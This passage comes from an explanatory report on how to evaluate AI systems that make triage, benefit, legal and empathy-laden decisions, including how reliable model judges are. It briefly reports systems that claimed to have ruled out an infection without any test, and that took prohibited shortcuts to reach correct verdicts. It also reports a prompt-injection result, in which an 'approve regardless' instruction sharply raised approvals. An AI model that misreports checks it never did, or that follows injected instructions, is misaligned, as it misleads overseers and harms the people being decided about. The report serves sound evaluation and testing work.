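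The formula starts with age, sex, any history of high blood pressure or diabetes, and nine common complaints. A decision tree then adjusts the estimate based on which symptoms the patient has, and the tool rounds the result to the nearest level. The tree also determines most of the yes-or-no questions that patients see. A language model, usually the older GPT-4o, helps extract symptoms from the records, rephrases the questions, chooses advice that fits the level, and writes the summary for clinicians.

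The researchers compared the levels both tools assigned with those triage nurses gave to 10,030 patients. They also ran each of 40 case descriptions 20 times with each tool and measured the share of runs that gave the most common level for that case.

| | Prompted tool | Rule-augmented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Same level, or one level more urgent | 86.1% | 67.2% |
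| Less urgent than the nurse's level | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| More urgent than the nurse's level | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients rated less urgent | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Share of runs giving the most common level | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The formula was bound to score a perfect 1.00 in this test because it took its inputs from fixed case data, so each rerun repeated the same calculation. In live use, its inputs would depend on what patients said and how the tool coded it, and both could vary. The prompted tool's level differed from its usual answer in about three runs out of 20, but this seldom affected its advice to patients. The advice was about equally stable for both tools, at 0.95 for the prompted tool and 0.96 for the formula-based tool.

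Even the 42.8% overstates the formula's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the same 10,030 patients they had fitted it to. When they fitted it to four-fifths of the patients and tested it on the rest, its accuracy was 39.6%.

The formula probably made some of its errors because it treated any symptom not mentioned in a record as absent. Among 551 patients with acute neurological complaints, it gave 58.3% a less urgent level than the nurse had, compared with 26.3% for the prompted tool. The formula did better than the prompted tool in a small test on strokes, heart attacks and blood clots in the lung, where its most common level was right in eight of 12 cases and the prompted tool's in six.

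The tools differed in how they set the triage level, how they asked questions and which language model they used, and neither applied a clinician's written triage rules, so these results don't show that rules make triage worse. To test that, researchers would need to give one model the same information with and without the rules.

### Disagreement among the judges

The same 40 cases also show how much the choice of judge matters. Two critical care clinicians scored 13 aspects of each tool's work from 1 to 6, giving the prompted tool an average of 5.75 and the other tool 4.63. Two postgraduate students without medical training, who scored only the conversation with the patient, also preferred the prompted tool. So did two language models acting as judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

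However, they often disagreed about which individual answers were good. The researchers measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two judges put the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Between clinicians and students, the correlation was 0.13 for the prompted tool and −0.12 for the other. Between clinicians and GPT-5.2, it averaged 0.19 for both tools, but this overstates their agreement because the average ignores minus signs and so counts opposite rankings as agreement.

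The prompted tool's high scores partly explain the weak correlations. Its clarity scores averaged 5.98 out of 6, so there were almost no differences to rank. But correlations were also weak for the rule-augmented tool, whose scores had more room to vary.

The rule-augmented tool scored higher than the prompted tool on a standard readability formula, by 87 points to 73, but clinicians found the prompted tool clearer. An evaluator who measured only stability and readability would have chosen the rule-augmented tool, which missed more urgent patients.

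GPT-5.2's scores for the rule-augmented tool matched the clinicians' scores more closely when it could see versions of the answers that the clinicians had corrected. The correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.73 for the appropriateness of the triage advice. Some of that gain was to be expected because the same clinicians wrote the corrections and gave the scores. They also knew which tool had produced each answer, which may have widened the gap between their ratings of the tools.

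### Changes that should not alter the decision

Rewording a request is the simplest irrelevant change. Rabanser and colleagues tested five paraphrases of each task and divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, capping the score at 1. Scores varied widely across models, although most models performed well under simulated technical faults such as a failed tool call.

That ratio can hide changes to individual decisions. If a paraphrase turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy is the same and the score is 1, but 20 people get a different decision. An evaluator should count the changed decisions in each direction and compare them with the changes that occur when the same input is rerun. If 8% of decisions change when nothing is altered and 10% change with a new surname, the name doesn't cause most of the changes.

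Labels that describe the patient are harder to test, because someone must decide which ones are irrelevant. A surname shouldn't affect triage, but age often should, and a psychiatric history sometimes should. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how Philip Jarrett and colleagues used later outcomes to avoid this problem. They took records from two US emergency departments, paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, and asked three open language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority.

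With neutral clinical information, all three models did well above chance. The researchers then added details to the record of the patient who later got worse and counted how often a model switched its choice to the other patient. Such a switch is harmful whether or not the detail is medically relevant.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports results from 221,556 comparisons and 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Both percentages are the highest rates for any model and hospital.

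Stigmatising descriptions raised the rate of harmful switches by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points compared with neutral ones. But some of the paired descriptions differ in their facts as well as their tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The recent heroin use is new medical information, so a model that responds to it isn't necessarily reacting to stigma. To isolate the effect of the wording, both versions would have to state the same facts, for example "17 visits in the past 12 months" and "a frequent flyer, with 17 visits in the past 12 months".

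Adding race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harmful switches. However, in a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which Alexander also describes, GPT-4 gave racially and gender-biased answers about diagnosis and care. The two studies used different models and tasks. Jarrett and colleagues found that bias varied a lot even among their three models, so a hospital has to test the model it plans to use.

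An evaluation should also test combinations of labels, as *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does with sex and race. A model might give women and men the same average urgency, and do the same for Black and white patients, yet still underrate the urgency of Black women's cases. Changes towards greater urgency also matter, because one group may then receive tests it doesn't need while other patients wait longer.

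### Changes that should alter it

A system that ignored most of the file would do very well on tests that change only irrelevant details. The evaluator therefore also needs contrast pairs, in which changing one relevant fact changes the right answer. A pair should count as correct only if both decisions are right, because a program that grants every application would get half the individual cases right but none of the pairs.

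The kidney-injury question in CliniCARE-Bench is an example of how precise these pairs can be. The test depends on creatinine, a waste product in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. A patient counts as injured if creatinine rises within 48 hours of the scan by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre, or to at least 1.5 times its earlier level. For a patient who starts at 1.0 and has two later readings, the answer is "yes" if the higher one is 1.3 and "no" if it is 1.2.

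Deleting one of the two readings should affect each case differently. A single reading of 1.3 is enough for "yes", but with a single reading of 1.2 the right answer becomes "not enough data", because the peak may have come later. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the thresholds no longer apply, and the right answer is "medically ambiguous" whatever the readings. A system that had learned only to look for a rise of 0.3 would pass the simplest pair and fail the others.

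### Hard constraints

A hard constraint is a rule that a system must not break, even if breaking it would improve results elsewhere. Such a rule can limit the decision itself or how the system reaches it. For example, a limit on the decision might ban granting Ms Hale's benefit to a household that is above the income limit and has more than $10,000 in savings.

Chatrath and colleagues tested constraints of the latter kind. For each type of question, clinicians listed prohibited shortcuts, such as relying on a billing code alone or treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. The researchers calculated *defect-free accuracy*, which counts a verdict only if it is correct and the system took no prohibited shortcut. Across 16 systems and 750 cases, ordinary accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and defect-free accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower.

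The correction changed the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, so about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited shortcut. GPT-5.5 lost the least, from 76.1% to 71.3%. It was also the main judge of whether systems had taken shortcuts, although a panel of five judges gave similar overall scores. The panel disagreed noticeably on 16% of the criteria, so small differences between systems mean little.

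One case concerned a patient with liver disease and fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had tested the fluid for infection, so the reference verdict was "not enough data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, and seven of those claimed to have ruled out infection, although there was no fluid test. The other three gave the correct verdict and would have received full marks if only the verdict were scored, but they had carried out none of the checks the clinicians required.

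Averaging constraint violations into a general score can make a dangerous system look safe. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtracting the result from 1. The most severe violations have a severity of 1, so a system that caused a disaster in 1% of cases would score 0.99. They therefore report safety separately from their overall reliability score. In their airline tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and the newest leading models violated constraints much less often than older ones.

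A hybrid system can enforce some constraints with ordinary code, such as by blocking any grant to a household that is above the income limit and has more than $10,000 in recorded savings. As with the omitted taxi fares, the block fails if the model enters the wrong figure, such as $1,200 when the bank statement shows $12,000. The evaluator should therefore include applications in which the decisive figure is hard to find or easy to misread.

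## How can empathy and sensitivity to context be tested?

Evaluators use the word "empathy" to mean at least three things: kind wording, a correct understanding of someone's situation, and a decision that changes when a relevant circumstance changes. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026) notes that health researchers use the term inconsistently and often don't make clear how they assessed empathy.

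Each of the three properties needs its own test, because a system can do well on one and badly on the others. It might write Ms Hale a warm letter about the strain of dialysis and then refuse her because it overlooked her taxi fares. It might correctly list the fares as a medical cost and still refuse her because it stopped at the income limit. Or it might grant her the benefit but tell her so in one curt sentence.

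| Property | Test on Ms Hale's application | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Kind wording | People who have applied for benefits rate the letter | They find it respectful and clear |
| Understanding | The system lists her monthly medical costs | $380 for medicines and $120 for taxi fares |
| Response to circumstances | The evaluator lowers the fares to $40 | The decision changes from grant to refuse |

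Two of the triage models that Srirag and colleagues tested showed understanding without a matching decision. They could list late warning signs, but those signs hardly affected the urgency levels they assigned. Whether a decision fits the person's own values is separate from all three.

### Adding a story, a neutral text or a fact

An evaluator can test the decision by adding different material to the same application. Ms Hale's neighbour has the same income, savings and medicines, but her fares are only $40. Her costs come to $420, and they would have to exceed $430 for her to qualify.

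| Added to the neighbour's file | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuse |
| A page about her loneliness since her husband died | Refuse |
| A page of the same length about a new bus shelter | Refuse |
| A receipt for wound dressings at $30 a month | Grant |

The neutral page about the bus shelter serves as a control, because any extra text can change a model's answer. The effect of the emotion is the approval rate with the sad story minus the approval rate with the neutral page. Adding the receipt, which brings the neighbour's costs to $450, shows whether a system ignores the story only because it refuses everybody.

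The evaluator should run the same set on an applicant who qualifies. Ms Hale should still get her benefit if her letter is rude or angry, just as her neighbour shouldn't be approved because of a sad letter.

### Eight models and nine fixed rules

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) used this design on nine invented scenarios, three each on university grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and needs 680. The researchers added a story about housing insecurity, added a neutral passage about a botanical garden, or raised the score to 700. They wrote each kind of change at three levels of intensity and in two styles, for 18 versions of each scenario and 162 prompts in all.

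In February 2026 they gave the prompts to eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several open models, with 20 runs of each. They varied the set-up in follow-up experiments. The table gives the change in approvals when a story replaced the neutral text.

| Experiment | Change in approvals (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
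| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Story placed among the facts, and no rule against using it | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Stories that another model wrote to be persuasive | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
| Three borderline cases | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Five immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |

This is good evidence that a sad story has little effect on decisions governed by clear numerical rules. One of the sample stories includes a plea for an exception, while its "neutral" counterpart includes a request that the office apply the rules strictly. That contrast should have widened any gap, but the main experiment found none.

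The evidence is weaker in the harder versions. Chun and Elkins treat any change within 3 points as negligible, but when the story appeared among the facts and no rule barred it, the interval extended to almost 6 points. An agency that files applicants' letters with their other papers is closer to this version than to the main experiment.

The models also had to respond when the facts changed, and they did so in 82.2% of runs. In two of the grade appeals, the rates were only 44.1% and 55.3%. Chun and Elkins attribute this to the difficulty of judging what counts as documentation. A model that often misses relevant evidence deserves little credit for ignoring an irrelevant story in the same scenario.

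As with paraphrases, an average near zero can hide changes in individual decisions. In the main experiment, decisions differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), with 88 changing to approval and 106 to refusal. In the test with persuasive stories, the reported share of pairs with different decisions was 43%. When a third of cases end in approval, randomly pairing decisions from unrelated cases would give about 44%, so the high figure may reflect a matching error. If the figure is correct, the small average change in that test should not reassure applicants.

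A model that ignores applicants' stories may still be open to manipulation. When the researchers put an instruction to approve regardless at the start of the prompt, approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model whose approvals hardly changed. Applicants can't normally write in that part of the prompt, so an agency would have to test separately for instructions hidden in a letter.

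### Are people more easily moved?

Chun and Elkins report that emotional stories affect people about 100 times as much as they affected the models. They measure effects with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The models' effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.003. The researchers put the human range at 0.3 to 0.8. In that range, an official who normally approves 35% of applications would approve 50% to 74% after reading sad stories.

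But nobody gave the nine scenarios to people. The human figures come from research on other tasks, such as choosing between gambles described as gains or losses, or disregarding inadmissible evidence as a juror. Such evidence may bear on the defendant's guilt, unlike a story that the researchers wrote to contain no relevant facts. Chun and Elkins call a human study on the same scenarios the most important next step.

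Two experiments that did give people and models the same task had different results. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while others read about one who showed no remorse. The difference was legally irrelevant, but the judges favoured the sympathetic defendant. It influenced law students less, and GPT-4o disregarded it and followed precedent.

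In the second experiment, from Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 had to decide which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. One of the laws capped the award at $250,000 instead of $750,000. The researchers compared the model with 61 federal judges from an earlier study, and this time sympathy for either party influenced neither the judges nor the model. How much sympathy influences people therefore depends on the task, so an agency would have to measure the effect among its own caseworkers.

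In the car accident case, the judges' decisions matched the answer scored as correct only 52% of the time, while GPT-5's always did. Some of the judges applied a fixed rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. Others applied a looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran point out that a judge who departs from the expected answer under the looser standard may be using discretion that the law allows.

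### When the story contains the evidence

The stories in the nine scenarios deliberately contain no relevant facts. For the immigration cases, Chun and Elkins also excluded rules with waivers under which an emotional account could support a valid claim. These choices isolate the effect of emotion but remove the cases in which an official most needs to read the story carefully. Ms Hale, for example, qualifies only because of a letter about her trips to dialysis.

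Copying the experiment's prompt could therefore do harm. Its loan rules make hardship narratives inadmissible, and a benefits system with the same instruction might ignore Ms Hale's letter. That system would pass every test in which the story is irrelevant but still refuse her.

A further contrast pair tests for this. The evaluator removes the receipt from the neighbour's file and instead has her mention the dressings halfway through her account of her husband's death. In one version the dressings cost $30 a month, which brings her costs to $450, so the right decision is to grant, or to ask for proof if the agency requires it. In the other they cost $5, which brings her costs to $425, so the right decision is to refuse. The emotion is the same in both versions, so only a system that picks out the figure and uses it can get both right.

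The immigration results suggest that any evaluation of legal decisions should include such tests. The average change was small, and it was exactly zero in the asylum case, where the stories described torture and persecution. But the approval rate of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, rose by 6.1 points after a story.

Discretion is harder to test. In one of the three borderline cases, a student has finished 40% of an assignment and the rule requires "substantial progress". Stories raised approvals by 8.2 points on average, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. The increase was 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 36.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast. These two effects were picked out as the largest from many comparisons, so they need to be replicated.

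Even a confirmed effect might not be a fault, because an official may properly consider why a student fell behind. The agency has to specify which circumstances count before an evaluator can judge whether the change is right. Chun and Elkins add that ignoring emotional content may be undesirable in areas such as disability accommodations, asylum and end-of-life care.

### Ratings of kind wording

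Most published comparisons of "empathy" between AI and professionals measure only the wording of replies. In the best known, from 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared physicians' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from Reddit. Health professionals judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The model is long out of date, and the physicians were volunteers answering strangers, but later studies have copied the design.

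*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot got significantly higher empathy ratings than the professionals. Dermatologists did better in the other two. The reviewers pooled 13 studies and found a standardised mean difference (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings) of 0.87 in favour of ChatGPT, or about two points on a ten-point scale. A random chatbot reply would seem more empathetic than a random human one about 73% of the time.

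The results behind the average vary widely, from a large human advantage to a chatbot advantage of more than 2. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question. The one study that used a validated questionnaire found a difference of just 0.15.

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02. Both reviews include the study by Ayers and colleagues, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

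None of the raters in the 15 studies was the patient who had asked the question. They were professionals, members of the public or patients with the same illness, and the ratings can depend on which group gives them. In a study of questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease, patients who read English replies rated ChatGPT's 1.32 points higher than the rheumatologists' on a ten-point scale, while specialists saw almost no difference. With Chinese replies, the specialists saw a clear advantage for ChatGPT and the patients did not. Clinicians and students also ranked answers very differently in the SAFE-Triage test.

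*Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) reports that longer replies get higher ratings for compassion. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full replies beat those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief replies were not significantly better. A benefits agency that compares a model's letters with its caseworkers' should therefore give both the same word limit. Otherwise, higher ratings for the model may only reflect that caseworkers lack the time to write longer letters.

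### The effect of an AI label

Raters in nearly all of these studies didn't know who had written each reply, but an agency may have to tell applicants that a letter came from AI. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) examined the effects of the text and the author label separately. The study used 65 of Ayers and colleagues' questions and asked 1,454 members of the public to imagine being the patient. Each participant read one reply, along with a statement about its author that was either true or false, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5.

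| | Participants told a chatbot wrote it | Participants told a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician's reply | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The text made a difference of about one point, and the label about a third of a point. Research assistants who didn't know who wrote each reply found more validation, reassurance and collaborative language in the chatbot's. They also found the physicians' replies much more hurried, which fits with physicians answering unpaid on a forum.

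The label's effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Ruben and colleagues kept only participants who passed attention checks, including one that asked them to recall the stated author. That left 978 people in the "physician" groups and 476 in the "chatbot" groups. If the groups started out equal, many more people failed the checks after reading that a chatbot had written the reply, and those who remained may not be typical. However, *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) reports a similar effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants, who found identical AI replies more empathetic when they believed a person had written them.

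People can also rate AI replies highly and still prefer to hear from a person. In four experiments reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a person or an AI system would respond to a painful or personal situation. They chose the person more often but gave the AI replies higher ratings. Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so those who avoided AI most contributed few of its ratings.

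An agency should test its letters with the disclosure that applicants will see, and ask recent applicants to rate the letters. It should also ask these applicants whether they would rather have dealt with a caseworker, because the ratings don't measure that preference.

### Who should grade the answers?

Evaluators can score a decision to grant or refuse without judging style, but someone has to grade the letter that goes with it. Experts can grade it directly or with a rubric. Because expert time is expensive, evaluators increasingly give the rubric to a *model judge*, a model that grades the output of other systems.

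*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge empathy in 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a larger group of online workers and three models answered 21 questions about the replies, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily.

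| Graders compared | Median kappa over 21 questions |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.58 |
| Experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| Experts and online workers | 0.33 |

The model was about as reliable as an expert at the median, but its reliability varied a lot by question. Its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the person to say more, but only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, where pairs of experts reached between 0.35 and 0.51. Encouragement is usually a question, which is easy to spot, whereas dismissal can sound friendly, as in one reply that began "Yea, we all wish things were different". An agency that relied on this model to judge its letters would get good data on encouragement but could miss letters that dismiss people's emotions.

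Expert agreement also limits what the grades can mean. When experts judged whether a supporter had used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding, their median agreement was only 0.43. Such low agreement is a reason to test understanding by asking for the facts of the case instead of grading whether a letter sounds understanding.

Experts' ratings also can't replace those of the person who receives the reply. On six questions that the support-seekers also answered, the experts' agreement with them was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the online workers. Kumar and colleagues caution that the support-seekers and the workers may simply both have given generous scores. An evaluator who wants to know how a letter makes applicants feel has to ask the applicants.

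### Judges that make the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that a majority vote among several model judges may catch few errors. The study, run in September and October 2026, compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-cost language models. The judges graded 5,003 items from seven public benchmarks, which cover essays, chemistry answers, dialogue and chatbot replies but do not focus on empathy.

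On every set of items with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human graders. On one set of chatbot replies, the average kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human graders. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors.

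Some of these "errors" may be differences in convention. The human graders followed each benchmark's original instructions, whereas the judges used rewritten rubrics, and most judges were stricter than the human graders. But an agency would have the same problem if its judges were consistently stricter or more lenient than its staff, and a vote among the judges wouldn't correct it.

Rao and Callison-Burch also ran baselines that did not use the text of the answer being graded. On the same set of chatbot replies, always giving one fixed score matched the human grade 60.0% of the time, while the three language models matched it 39.2% to 54.6% of the time. On another set, a baseline based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1%, and no judge scored significantly higher. A judge can therefore appear to assess quality even if it only recognises who wrote the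 answer.

### How to validate a judge

Validation starts with a random sample of real letters that at least two experts grade independently. For each question in the rubric, the evaluator compares how closely the model judge agrees with the experts to how closely the experts agree with each other. If the experts disagree widely, the question needs rewriting before people or a model use it. If the experts agree with each other but the judge doesn't agree with them, people should keep grading that question.

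Kumar and colleagues found that splitting a seven-point scale into "high" and "low" at a convenient point could produce a perfect F1 score on questions where kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Evaluators should keep the full scale, report kappa for each question, and add a baseline that gives every letter the most common score.

Random letters may include few serious failures, so the evaluator also needs letters written to test the judge. For Ms Hale, four letters are enough to check whether the judge confuses kindness with correctness: a kind one and a blunt one that grant the benefit, and a kind one and a blunt one that refuse it. The judge's score for wording should depend only on the tone, and its score for correctness only on the decision. If the kind refusal scores higher for correctness than the blunt refusal, the judge is rewarding tone. The evaluator can also compare scores for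 longer and shorter versions of the same letter to check whether the judge favours length.

Finally, people should grade a random sample of the letters on which all the model judges agree. The evaluator should repeat the whole check whenever the judge's model, prompt or rubric changes. PRBench validated only GPT-4.1 as a judge, and only on legal and financial answers, so an agency can't assume that its own judge will grade benefit letters as reliably.

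## How are decisions tested when experts disagree on the right answer?

A car hits a thief and the person trying to stop the theft. The thief's injuries are more serious, and a medic has to decide whom to treat first. One medic might go by the injuries alone, while another might first treat the person who was hurt doing the right thing. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) gave this case to Mistral-7B, a small open language model, which chose to treat the thief first. When they prompted it to favour patients with more moral merit, it chose the other person.

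If no binding rule sets the order of treatment, the evaluator has no reference answer. Later outcomes don't provide one either because, as with selective labels, nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. The medics may also agree on the medical facts and still disagree about whom to treat first.

The evaluator should first find out why the experts disagree. If two officials disagree about Ms Hale's taxi fares, the agency's written guidance settles the matter and one of them is wrong. Experts may also disagree because one had less information or overlooked something. A question is truly contested only if experts still disagree once they all have the same facts and have checked their reasoning.

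### Four possible targets

Suppose ten experienced medics consider the case. Six would treat the thief first and four would treat the other person. An evaluator could use their answers in four ways.

| Target | What the system has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Treat the thief first | Counts the considered view of four medics as an error |
| Full spread of answers | Choose the thief in about 60% of such cases | Can leave a patient's place in the queue to chance |
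| Set of acceptable answers | Treat either of them before anyone with minor injuries | Can't rank two systems that both stay within the set |
| One named person's way of deciding | Choose as that medic would | Copies that medic's prejudices too |

The choice of target can change which system scores higher. If 60% of medics treat the thief first, a system that always does the same agrees with a randomly chosen medic 60% of the time. A system that randomly picks the thief in 60% of cases matches the spread of the medics' choices perfectly, but agrees with a randomly chosen medic only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

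DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a precedent for the second target in medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ or a tumour ends, so researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. They call the program comparable to a human if it stays within that range over many trials. The analogy with triage is imperfect because an outline can fall between two experts' lines, while the choice of whether to treat the thief or the other person first has no middle option.

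The third target needs somebody to set the limits. An answer doesn't become acceptable just because one expert gave it.

### How In the Moment set out to test trust

The fourth target is the subject of In the Moment, a research programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in March 2022. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, programme manager Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

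DARPA planned to give the same scenarios to three kinds of decision-maker: an AI system given information about a person's decision-making attributes, a baseline system without that information, and a human triage professional as a control. Other professionals would then read the decisions without knowing who or what had made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. Hiding the source matters because people rate the same text differently when they think AI wrote it, as the research on empathy showed.

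In McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, the evaluation team measured four attributes:

- *Merit focus* is how far someone prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far someone prioritises patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- *Personal safety* is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
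- *Search or stay* is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

### From a prompt to an aligned system

An AI system must be adjustable before anyone can align it with a particular medic. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested one method on 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. In each scenario, one choice reflected a high level of an attribute and another a low level. The scenario's author assigned these labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. The reference answers are therefore researchers' judgments of what a person with that attribute would do, rather than observed choices.

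The prompt defines the attribute and describes how someone with a high or low level of it decides. The researchers then added a form of voting. The model answers five times with the prompt for the target and five times with the prompt for its opposite, and each option c gets the score

score(c) = n₊(c) − n₋(c)

where n₊ is its number of votes under the target prompt and n₋ its number under the opposite prompt. Suppose the target is high moral desert. If the thief gets one vote under the target prompt and three under the opposite prompt, the thief's score is 1 − 3 = −2. The other person's is 4 − 2 = 2, so the system treats that person first. The subtraction cancels any preference that the model shows under both prompts.

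The table gives the share of answers that matched the target, averaged over high and low targets.

| Model | No target | Target in the prompt | Target and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50% | 78% | 85% |

The baseline was bound to score 50%, because a system that isn't given the target gives answers that each match either the high or the low level, so every answer is right for one target and wrong for the other. Beating this baseline shows only that a model can follow a description of an attribute, which Falcon-7B could not do.

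Ravichandran and colleagues built ALIGN, an open-source tool for comparing such methods, and ran the same scenarios on newer models in 2025. Four language models scored 66% to 75% when the prompt included the target but no voting was used. Two versions of Kaleido, a model that estimates how relevant a value is to a choice and whether the value counts for or against that choice, scored 81% and 83%. Kaleido scored 100% on protocol focus, but that attribute has only three scenarios, each with a high and a low target, so one different answer would have lowered the score by 17 points. On fairness, both versions scored 50%, no better than a system with no target.

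Later work moved the final choice from the model to a formula. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from ALIGN's developer, Kitware, describes a hybrid version in which the model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a distance formula then picks the option closest to the target. The target can be a middling level of the attribute, which a choice between "high" and "low" prompts can't express.

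### What 64 military medical staff chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant first answered questions that measured the attributes. The researchers then picked the AI targets closest to and furthest from that person's profile. Participants saw decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned system and the unaligned baseline, and rated their trust in each.

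Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers tested one attribute at a time and 0.23 when they tested several together. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time.

A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22²). This is compatible with the 85%, because someone who trusts one system only slightly more can still choose it every time. But the forced choice had no "neither" option, so the 85% doesn't show that participants would delegate a real decision to either system. The comparison also left out the human professional that DARPA had planned to include, so it doesn't show whether participants would have preferred a colleague.

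The choices also don't show that the aligned system made better decisions. McVay and de Visser (2025) say in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems* that evaluators have to ask whether aligned systems are better, as well as whether people trust them more.

The attribute questions seem to measure something real. In a virtual-reality exercise, participants' answers predicted aspects of their behaviour, including the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated.

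Earlier trials in the programme had mixed results. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) studied two other attributes, the priority a medic gives to saving the most lives and to patients' later quality of life. Among 32 medical professionals, alignment did not significantly predict trust on either attribute. When the researchers shortened the scenarios, added injury-severity scores and tried again, alignment predicted trust only for the priority given to saving the most lives. It predicted trust for both attributes after they changed the scoring method, but a method developed after the results are known provides weaker evidence than one fixed beforehand.

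A person's way of deciding is hard to reduce to one number. A medic who always takes a middle course and one who switches between extremes can have the same average. In an early test, Cohn and colleagues found that single-number targets gave alignment scores of only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions they had designed to match perfectly. They then described each person by a probability distribution over many answers instead. They estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, but the trial with 32 participants used about 12 per attribute, and the next one used six per scenario. Profiles based on so few questions can make the link between alignment and trust look weaker than it is.

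Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) says the programme's second phase moves beyond medicine to cybersecurity, where the triage results may not carry over.

### Three imaginary insurance buyers

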